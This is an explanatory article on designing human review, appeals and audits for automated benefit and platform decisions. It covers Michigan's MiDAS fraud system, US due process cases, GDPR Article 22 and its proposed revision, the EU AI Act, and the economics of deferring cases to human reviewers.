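# Combining machine-learning decisions with human review: how to design appeals, audits and feedback that protect rights

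## What it means to combine a model's decisions with human review

Government agencies, insurers and online platforms use computer models to decide cases about people's benefits, medical care, user accounts and jobs, or to recommend decisions that an employee then signs. A model here is any program that turns the facts of a case into a score, a flag or a proposed outcome. Machine-learning models learn their rules from past cases, while others follow rules that officials wrote by hand. All of them make mistakes, and the institutions that use them generally promise that people will catch those mistakes.

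Human review means that a person with the authority to change the outcome examines the case. Much of what is called human review doesn't meet this definition. For example, an employee who can open the file but must follow the program's answer is not reviewing the case. Nor are help desk staff who explain a refusal to the person who received it.

### The stages of a case

A claim for unemployment benefit passes through roughly seven stages, and a person can enter at any of them.

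| Stage | What happens | Where a person can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agency gathers the claim form, wage records and earlier files | An employee checks a doubtful record or calls the claimant |
| Model output | The program produces a score, a flag or a recommendation | The agency sends the case to a person instead of letting the model decide it (deferral) |
| First-instance decision | The agency makes its first decision on the claim, before any appeal | A reviewer accepts the model's recommendation or departs from it (override) |
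| Notice | The agency sends the outcome, the reasons and the deadline for a challenge | An employee checks that the notice arrived and that its reasons fit the case |
| Appeal | The claimant asks for a second examination | An appeal officer or judge decides |
| Audit | The agency or an outsider picks decisions to examine, whether or not anyone complained | An auditor works through the sample |
| Correction | The agency changes the outcome and pays what it owes | Staff repair the faulty rule and look for other people it harmed |

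The first decision can be made by the model alone, by a person alone, or by a person who sees the model's recommendation. Human review at this stage can stop an error before it hurts anyone, but it delays every claimant whose file has to wait for a reviewer, including the large majority whose outcome will not change. An appeal does not delay claimants who are satisfied with the decision, but those who appeal must understand the notice, meet the deadline and, often, live without the money in the meantime.

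### Wrongful denials and wrongful grants

A wrongful denial refuses a benefit to someone entitled to it, and a wrongful grant gives a benefit to someone who is not. For a given model, the agency can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, if the model scores claims for eligibility and the agency refuses those below a cut-off, raising the cut-off prevents some wrongful grants but causes more wrongful denials.

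A claimant wrongly denied unemployment benefit bears the whole loss at once, typically just after losing their wages. A wrongful grant costs the fund that pays the benefit, and so taxpayers or contributing employers, who each lose too little to notice. People refused a benefit have a reason to complain, but hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received, so an agency that counts only its appeals will miss almost all wrongful grants.

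Losses from wrongful grants can be very large. Michigan Public's *Audit* (2021) reported the state Auditor General's estimate that Michigan's unemployment agency overpaid pandemic-related claims by $3.9 billion. In April 2020, the agency's leaders had explained the trade-off between fast payment and the risk of overpayment to the governor's office. A few years earlier, the same agency had wrongly denied people benefits.

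### MiDAS, the Michigan fraud-detection system

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, traces the purchase to the 2008 recession. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

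The fullest official account of how MiDAS worked comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). The software ran on logic trees, fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency supplied and a contractor coded. The judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It compared the wages reported by employers with those reported by claimants and issued a questionnaire when they disagreed. Claimants had ten days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and fourteen if they used paper. MiDAS found fraud by default if a claimant did not answer, or if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even when she indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. A fraud finding depended on intent, but MiDAS had no programming that could establish it.

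If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for the overpaid benefits, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. It then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency garnished wages if the refunds did not cover the debt. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, faced a claim for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

Many of the discrepancies arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives $500 of wages in every week, so the claimant seems to have hidden earnings during the seven weeks on benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Averaging accounted for 72 percent of reversals in the interim count in the Michigan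 Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 15 percent, staff had contacted the claimant and obtained information missing from the file.

State law let the accused ask the agency for a redetermination, then go to an administrative law judge (a hearing officer for disputes with agencies), ask that judge for a rehearing, and continue to an appellate commission and the state courts. Poor notice weakened these protections. According to the complaint, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised it in an earlier opinion, MiDAS searched claims up to six years old and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. The later notices gave a reason for the overpayment but not for the conclusion that it was intentional, and they didn't mention the right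 to appeal late for good cause. Many claimants discovered the debt after the deadline to appeal.

Even a prompt appeal did not always stop collection. The Michigan Supreme Court took the facts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) from the complaint. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The state's hearing office sent his protest back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015 while the matter was still open. In September the agency reviewed what he had submitted, found that he had been eligible all along, and declared its findings void. The queue for hearings had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a report on the Auditor General's audit by FOX 17 (2016), a local broadcaster.

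The parties disputed whether people took part in the fraud findings. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit worked from the complaint and described a process with no human involvement. The evidence the parties later exchanged was less clear. An examiner had opened Cahoo's fraud case. In the file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness attributed the findings to an examiner, although the log showed automatic status changes a few seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan thought human involvement mattered less than the defendants hoped, because staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees, which required a fraud finding whenever the claimant failed to respond. That seems right, because a person who must reach the program's answer adds no independent judgment.

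Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and then re-examined the old ones. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the agency's parent department, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives the final count. Staff reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer alone had decided and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had been referred to an investigator, about 44,000 in total. Only 4,955 cases from the period, about one in fourteen, had gone through appeals.

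These figures come from the agency's review of its own work, not from an outside audit. The gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure what the investigators contributed, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and they may have received the ones with better evidence. Most of the reversals concerned people who had received money they were not owed but had not meant to cheat. In these cases the agency made two errors. It wrongly granted the money, then falsely accused the claimant of fraud, and the accusation harmed the claimant, as a wrongful denial does. The better-known error rate of 93 percent comes from a partial review in 2016, in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union newspaper.

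Repairing the harm took most of a decade. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) sets out the terms of a federal settlement, which requires the agency to have trained staff decide every potential fraud case, send notices by post as well as by email, and delay collection while an appeal is pending. The legislature banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and in January 2024, Carr reports, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

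The claimants did worse in their federal damages suit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), where the Sixth Circuit held two agency supervisors immune. It did so because the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance of a hearing before they lost any property, and no clearly established law required more in their case. The court did not decide whether the forms violated due process. The right to appeal helped defeat the suit, even though nobody had appealed some 44,000 bad findings.

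### Mechanism design and the people in the process

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people who act on their own interests and private information produce the result the designer wants. The textbook case is an auction. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and bidders have no reason to reveal it if the winner pays whatever he bid. Suppose instead that the highest sealed bid wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the painting at $100 gains nothing by bidding $80, since his bid no longer sets his price, and he could lose the painting to someone who bid $90, which he would gladly have paid. If he bids $120, he might have to pay $110, more than the painting is worth to him. Bidding his true value is therefore his best choice whatever the others do. Economists call rules incentive-compatible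 when each participant does best by doing what the designer intends.

A review process also has a designer, usually a legislature or the head of an agency, and sometimes a court that approves a settlement. The process has five main participants. The claimant knows things that the file may not contain, such as which weeks she worked, but will supply them only if someone asks her clearly and in time. The reviewer's effort is hard to observe, a problem economists call hidden effort. A reviewer who agrees with the model after reading a file for half an hour leaves the same record as one who agrees after ten seconds, so a supervisor who counts completed files rewards the faster one. The agency pays for every review, and each error it finds brings a refund and some embarrassment. The contractor that builds or runs the software does what its contract requires. The auditor has less stake in the original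 decision but sees only the cases he samples, often years after the decision.

In Michigan, a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions, which would have been a real improvement on what the agency built. But under its plan, examiners would have had to wait for a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system. A second signature can guard against careless overrides and favours, but requiring it only for disagreement makes agreeing easier in every doubtful case, and outsiders cannot see how often examiners agreed despite their doubts.

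The agency also had information about its errors, but the rules gave nobody who knew about the problem the power to stop it, and officials who had that power had little reason to ask. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a 2021 opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The director turned off automatic fraud decisions only after staff alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often. When the Department of Labor warned in September 2015 that an automated system may not make fraud findings, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

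Even a conscientious reviewer with plenty of time can accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and it means that incentives do not explain every failure.

### Where the person belongs

There are three main positions on where to put human judgment. The first requires a person in every decision, or at least every adverse one. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece about automated benefit systems, says, "A machine can recommend, but it should never decide." The second, proposed by the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen and his co-authors, lets the model decide and brings in a person only on appeal. The third, associated with Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, relies mainly on oversight of the institution rather than checks on individual cases. The institution has to justify its use of the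 model and its evidence that review works.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose a form of institutional oversight in which an agency has people decide a random set of cases by hand and compares the model's results with theirs. Because the cases are chosen at random, they include those of people who would never have complained.

MiDAS is a difficult case for the first two positions. Investigators handled 22,589 of the cases, and the agency still withdrew 44 percent of those findings, so having a person in the process guarantees little. People appealed one case in fourteen, so a reviewer at the end of the process may never see most of the errors. Defenders of either position can fairly answer that Michigan tried a poor version, in which staff had to follow logic trees and notices went to accounts that people no longer used. Federal reviewers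 and state auditors did identify the faults, so institutional oversight eventually worked in that sense, but by then the system had been running for about two years.

### A hypothetical agency

Real agencies rarely know how many of their decisions are wrong, which makes it hard to compare designs on real data. This example therefore uses an invented agency and invented figures. The agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year. Its model denies 20,000 of them, 2,000 wrongly. A person takes half an hour to review a file and two hours to decide an appeal. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agency grants no claims wrongly, so the wrongful denials are its only errors.

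Reviewers would spend 10,000 hours a year reading every denial before it takes effect, or five hours for each wrongful denial prevented if they caught every error. If the agency relied on appeals alone and exactly the 2,000 wrongly denied people appealed, the work would take 4,000 hours. In practice, some people who were correctly denied will appeal, and some who were wrongly denied will not. Appeals take less staff time than reviewing every denial as long as fewer than 5,000 people, a quarter of everyone denied, appeal.

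However, staff time is a poor measure on its own. If wrongly denied people appealed at the rate seen in Michigan, about 150 of the 2,000 would appeal, and the other 1,850 would go without the benefit no matter how well the appeal officers worked. The agency cannot simply find those people, because it doesn't know which 2,000 of its 20,000 denials are wrong.

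## Deciding what may be automated and what the law asks of the human

Before the invented agency chooses which denials a person should check, it has to know whether the law lets the model deny anyone on its own. Some laws require a person to take part before a decision takes effect. Others let the model decide and give the claimant a right to human review afterwards, usually only if she asks. American law applies constitutional rules from the 1970s that cover any government decision, automated or not, while the European Union has a rule specifically about automated decisions.

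### Due process in the United States

The U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare recipients in New York City. When a caseworker thought a family no longer qualified, the recipient could write to a more senior official but could not argue her case in person until after the payments had stopped. The Court held that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments. The city had to give the recipient timely notice with reasons, and let her speak, present evidence, question witnesses against her and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide on the evidence from the hearing and explain the decision.

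The Court's main reason was that people on welfare have nothing else to live on, so a family that loses its payments by mistake cannot wait for a refund. The Court also doubted that letters were a fair substitute for a hearing, since many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper and could not see which points troubled the official.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court refused the same protection to George Eldridge, who received disability benefits. The state agency had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors and told him by letter that it believed his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but the payments stopped. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, although claimants typically waited more than a year for the outcome.

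Justice Lewis Powell's opinion weighs three factors. The first is the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose. The second is the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it. The third is the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take.

The Court's comparison can be written as an inequality, though the Court put no numbers on it. If V is the loss from a wrong decision, Δp is how much the extra procedure lowers the chance of a wrong decision, and C is the procedure's cost per case, then the government owes the procedure when Δp × V > C.

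In the invented agency, one denial in ten is wrong. Suppose reviewers who read every denial for half an hour would catch half the errors. Then Δp is 0.05, and the agency should review the files if preventing a wrongful denial is worth more than ten hours of staff time (0.5 ÷ 0.05). If the agency instead held a two-hour hearing before every denial and caught all the errors, it would need 40,000 hours rather than 10,000 and would prevent 1,000 more wrongful denials, at 30 extra hours each. The agency might therefore owe its claimants a file review but not a hearing.

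Eldridge lost partly because disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court assumed that he could fall back on other income or on welfare. That assumption looks weak, because Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that the family was sleeping in one bed. The Court also thought that doctors' written reports were reliable, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. This distinction matters for automation. A model can often check wages against a record, but Michigan's fraud findings depended on what claimants had intended, which is much closer to the kind of question that led the Court to require a hearing in *Goldberg*.

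The Court also had trouble with the error rate. Officials had reversed 58.6 percent or 3.3 percent of the decisions, depending on how the parties counted. The 58.6 percent figure covered only people who had pursued an appeal, and presumably many of them had good cases. Dividing the later reversals by all denials gave 3.3 percent, which is the true error rate only if every unchallenged denial was correct. Michigan's review of unappealed cases shows how wrong that assumption can be. Powell concluded that statistics like these rarely settle whether a procedure is fair, which is reasonable, but it leaves judges to estimate Δp by intuition.

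Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that the test reduces due process to accuracy and cost. People also care about having a say in decisions about their own lives and about officials treating them with respect, even when a hearing would not change the result. The test also relies on averages, because Powell judged procedures by how they work in the generality of cases. A model that is wrong in a tenth of its denials overall might be wrong in half of its denials to people with irregular earnings, and the average would hide this.

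Better models will make the disagreement about dignity more important. If only 200 of the agency's denials were wrong, the same half-hour review would take 100 hours for each error caught, and *Mathews* would hardly support it. Someone who believes that the state owes a refused claimant a human listener would still want the review. A defender of automation can answer that a hearing afterwards also provides a listener, and that a quick, correct decision is a form of respect too. The right to be heard seems a good argument for having a person somewhere in the process, but it does little to settle when, which in *Goldberg* depended on need.

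Both cases concerned people who were already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants, like those in the invented agency, have the same constitutional protection, although many lower courts have held that they do.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone.

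Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The word "solely" is harder to interpret, because a company could escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Guidelines that European privacy regulators adopted in 2017 rule this out by requiring meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". Michigan's examiners would probably fail this standard, because they had to follow the same logic trees as the software.

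Article 22 gives the person a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, and lawyers have disagreed about whether this is a right to object or a ban. If it is only a right to object, an organisation can automate until somebody does. The regulators read it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, and the EU's Court of Justice has since agreed. The difference is very large for people who do not know that a program decided their case, because they would not know to object.

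The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if the automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

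This list of safeguards does not automatically cover most benefits agencies, which would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not require these to include human intervention. Under recital 71, an explanatory passage in the regulation, safeguards should include human intervention in every case, but recitals are not binding. National legislatures therefore largely determine how much human review benefit claimants get.

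Organisations must also tell people that they use automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, as Rijo recounts, the Court of Justice held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to explain. The right to contest a decision is of little use without this information, as the Michigan claimants found when their notices omitted the reasons for the fraud finding.

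### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Two companies can also split a decision so that neither seems to make it automatically. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The bureau explained its method only in general terms, and argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

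The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the lender would have to explain a decision without knowing its logic, and the bureau, which knew the logic, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

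The ruling matters to any agency whose staff sign what a model recommends, because a human signature does not settle whether the score determined the decision. But the Court did not say how much reliance is "strong", and a high rate of agreement does not prove it. The invented agency's model is right in 18,000 of its 20,000 denials, so even a perfect reviewer would agree with 90 percent of them. A reviewer who agreed every time would miss all 2,000 errors. To distinguish between these reviewers, a regulator needs evidence of what they do when the model is wrong.

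### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns a case in which, according to the regulator, no human reviewed the decisions. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority confirmed that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts. The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, filed a collective complaint in 2020. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU privacy regulators, reports 171 complainants and dates the conduct to 2018–2022.

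Uber's systems checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or drivers accepting trips they didn't intend to complete, and temporarily blocked suspected drivers from their accounts. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were found to be automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", and significant ones because a blocked driver could not earn. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

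Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that the company says fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated an account without human review, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The disagreement about permanent blocks is factual, and press accounts of Uber's position differ. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber told Reuters it "no longer" makes such decisions using automated systems alone, which would be consistent with its having done so before.

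The number of drivers is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but it does not make an automated block lawful. Nor does the chance Uber's policies give drivers to dispute the block afterwards. Under Article 22, human intervention on request is a safeguard for automated decisions that one of the exceptions already allows. Uber's argument about brief suspensions is stronger, because a platform that suspects ongoing fraud has a reason to act before anyone can read the file, and an hour-long block does much less harm than a month-long one. Still, a driver who lives on each day's fares may not be able to afford even a short block.

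The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not from the drivers' losses, and the drivers receive none of it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a separate claim for compensation. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

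While that appeal is pending, the EU may change the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several digital laws. Its new Article 22 would allow automated decisions that meet certain conditions, whereas the current version gives people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, described this as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions.

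The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception. At present, a company may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for the contract if an employee could just as well make the decision. Under the proposal, the availability of a human alternative would no longer count against the company. EDRi warned that automation could then become the default in employment and credit. The EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which regulates the EU's own institutions, asked for clearer wording on automated decisions. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle.

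The member states addressed part of this criticism. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, their compromise preserves the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, restores the "right not to be subject" and keeps the right to human intervention under the contract and consent exceptions. But it keeps the looser contract test, so a bank could automate its loan decisions even if its staff could make them. If several automated methods worked equally well, the bank should choose the least intrusive.

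The change to the contract test probably matters more in practice than the argument about permission and prohibition. Some credit and employment decisions would get human review on request instead of beforehand. The change would make little difference to a benefits agency, which does not usually rely on a contract.

None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two sides reach a deal, the current Article 22 applies.

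### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies when a person takes the final decision with a model's help, so it covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness and job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

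An agency could still comply without having someone read every file, as long as trained staff monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong. The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, for example by facial recognition, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of one of these systems to make a decision that seriously and adversely affects them. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to reconsider the case. A claimant who learns that the model misread her wages therefore needs another law to get the decision changed.

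The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The Council approved the change on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The new starting dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and the later one to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Because the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical force before these duties apply.

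### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since moved away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. Rijo notes that Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions, though tighter restrictions apply to those involving sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so an organisation cannot avoid these duties by adding a token reviewer.

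A British benefit claimant is no longer protected by the general ban on solely automated decisions, but she has a right to human intervention. Article 22 does not itself guarantee that right to a claimant in an EU country whose law authorises automation. Whether the British claimant is better off depends on what the EU country's law provides and on whether she would ask for human intervention.

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement to require for each automated system. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a questionnaire about a planned system, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The levels depend on how seriously the decisions could affect people and how easily the government could reverse the effects. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision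 at the two higher ones.

This resembles the *Mathews* comparison, except that the department does it once for the whole system, before anyone has lost a benefit. This helps people facing the most serious decisions, who get a human without having to ask. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own project and has some reason to choose the answers that lead to a lower level. The directive is also an internal government policy that covers federal departments, not private companies or provincial benefits offices.

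### Bills in Australia and New Zealand

Australia has no general rule like Article 22, and individual laws authorise particular agencies to let computers decide. Its government began to reconsider after Robodebt, a debt-collection scheme that, like Michigan's system, wrongly averaged people's earnings over time. A royal commission on Robodebt recommended better legal and ethical governance of automated decisions. iTnews reported that by mid-2026 the government had asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for such decisions across federal agencies.

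A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Such decisions are much harder to automate than checking a date of birth. For example, deciding whether a particular form of support is reasonable for an applicant requires weighing her circumstances.

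Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would automate judgements normally left to people while making the results harder to review. Supporters of automation usually argue that it makes decisions more consistent, since two officials can reach different answers on the same facts. That argument is stronger when a clear rule decides the case than when the law deliberately leaves room for circumstances nobody listed in advance. Australians were already having a similar argument about an aged-care tool whose results human assessors could not override.

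Australians may also have trouble finding out whether a computer decided their case, which would make any right to ask for human involvement hard to use. The country's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None published a policy on how they used it.

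New Zealand's government introduced the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026. The Green Party (2026), which opposes the bill, says it would allow the automation of "any and all decisions on benefits". The party argues that a program cannot judge what a family needs in a given week or whether the rules fit its situation. Officials might not automate every decision, but if the party's description is accurate, the bill would leave that choice to them, and the same permission would cover simple payments and difficult refusals.

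### Before the decision or afterwards

The rules already on the books divide as follows. Other laws may add separate rights of appeal.

| Rule | Status in late October 2026 | Person before the decision | Person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. due process | In force | A hearing before welfare payments stop; often only written notice and a chance to reply for other benefits | Normally a hearing, if the person asks in time |
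| GDPR Article 22 | In force; changes under negotiation | Required unless an exception applies | On request under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise the authorising law decides |
| EU AI Act | Oversight duties for benefits, credit and hiring start on 2 December 2027 | Staff must be able to intervene, but need not read each case | An explanation, not a new decision |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Not generally required; tighter rules for sensitive data | On request |
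| Canada's directive | In force for federal departments | Required at the two higher impact levels | Through existing appeal routes |

If the law required a person at the invented agency to decide all 100,000 claims at half an hour each, the work would take 50,000 hours a year, five times as much as reviewing only the denials. The 80,000 people whose claims the model grants would also have to wait. Human review on request would take far less time, but at Michigan's appeal rate it would reach few of the people wrongly denied.

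## Choosing which cases a person sees before the decision takes effect

If an agency cannot review every claim and does not want to rely on claimants to ask for review, it can send some cases to a person and let the model decide the rest. This works only if the agency can tell in advance which decisions a person would improve.

### The deferral rule

Take a single claim. Suppose the model would decide it wrongly with probability m and a reviewer would decide it wrongly with probability h. A wrong decision causes a loss of L, and the review costs c. If the model decides, the expected loss is m × L. If the reviewer decides, it is h × L, plus c for the review. The agency should therefore defer the claim when m × L > h × L + c, which rearranges to

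(m − h) × L > c.

Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of error on a claim, the reviewer has a 2 percent chance, a mistake costs $2,000 and the half-hour review costs $25. The expected cost is $200 if the model decides and $65 if the reviewer does ($40 from possible errors plus $25 for the review), so the agency should defer the claim to the reviewer. With the same reviewer and costs, it should defer any claim on which the model's chance of error is above 3.25 percent.

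This is the *Mathews* comparison again, except that the agency works out the reduction in error for each claim rather than for a whole procedure. That partly answers Mashaw's complaint about averages, because a claimant with irregular earnings can get a review even if the model is accurate for most people. L has to include the claimant's losses, though, because an agency that counted only its own refunds and embarrassment would defer very few claims.

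L, the harm from an error, can also differ between the two kinds of error. Suppose a wrongful grant does only $500 of harm, and a review would cut the chance of error from 6 percent to 2 percent. The review is then worth $80 for a recommended denial and $20 for a recommended grant, so the agency should defer only the denial.

### When there are too few reviewers

In the invented agency, a tenth of the 20,000 denials are wrong, so the average denial easily passes this test. Reading them all would take 10,000 hours. If the agency has only 2,500 hours, it can read 5,000 files and must leave many others unread, even though reviewing them would have been worth the money.

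The agency should then rank the denials by the expected gain from review, (m − h) × L, and work down from the top. If reviewers read a file with an expected gain of $60 and skip one with an expected gain of $160, swapping the two prevents another $100 of expected loss in the same review time. The agency can keep making such swaps until no unread file has a larger gain than a file it reads. If some files take longer than others, it should rank them by gain per hour.

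*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If a system may consult a person in at most a fixed share of cases, the best policy is to do so when the expected gain from consulting exceeds a cut-off, set just high enough to stay within that share. The agency can read a quarter of its denials, so its cut-off is the expected gain that only a quarter of them exceed.

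Ranking cases by the expected gain from review can give a very different order from ranking them by the model's uncertainty. For example, it may be hard for anyone to judge from a file whether two people at the same address are living as a couple. If the model is wrong on 30 percent of such claims and the reviewer on 28 percent, a review gains only $40 on average. If an error costs the same on a claim where the model is wrong 10 percent of the time and the reviewer 2 percent, a review gains four times as much, yet a ranking by uncertainty would put that claim far lower.

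### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea of a machine that declines to answer dates from C. K. Chow's work of 1957, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). Under Chow's rule, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) gives an answer unless its chance of error exceeds a fixed threshold. An agency would be following the rule if it deferred every claim whose chance of error was above 3.25 percent. The rule doesn't depend on who receives the deferred cases, so it gives the best result only if that person is equally reliable on all of them.

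David Madras and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2018 with a method called learning to defer. The training data contain the facts of each past case, the right answer, and what a person decided, so the system can estimate where people and the model each make mistakes. According to Mou and colleagues, Madras's team showed that accounting for a person's strengths and biases can improve both accuracy and fairness over a fixed rejection rule.

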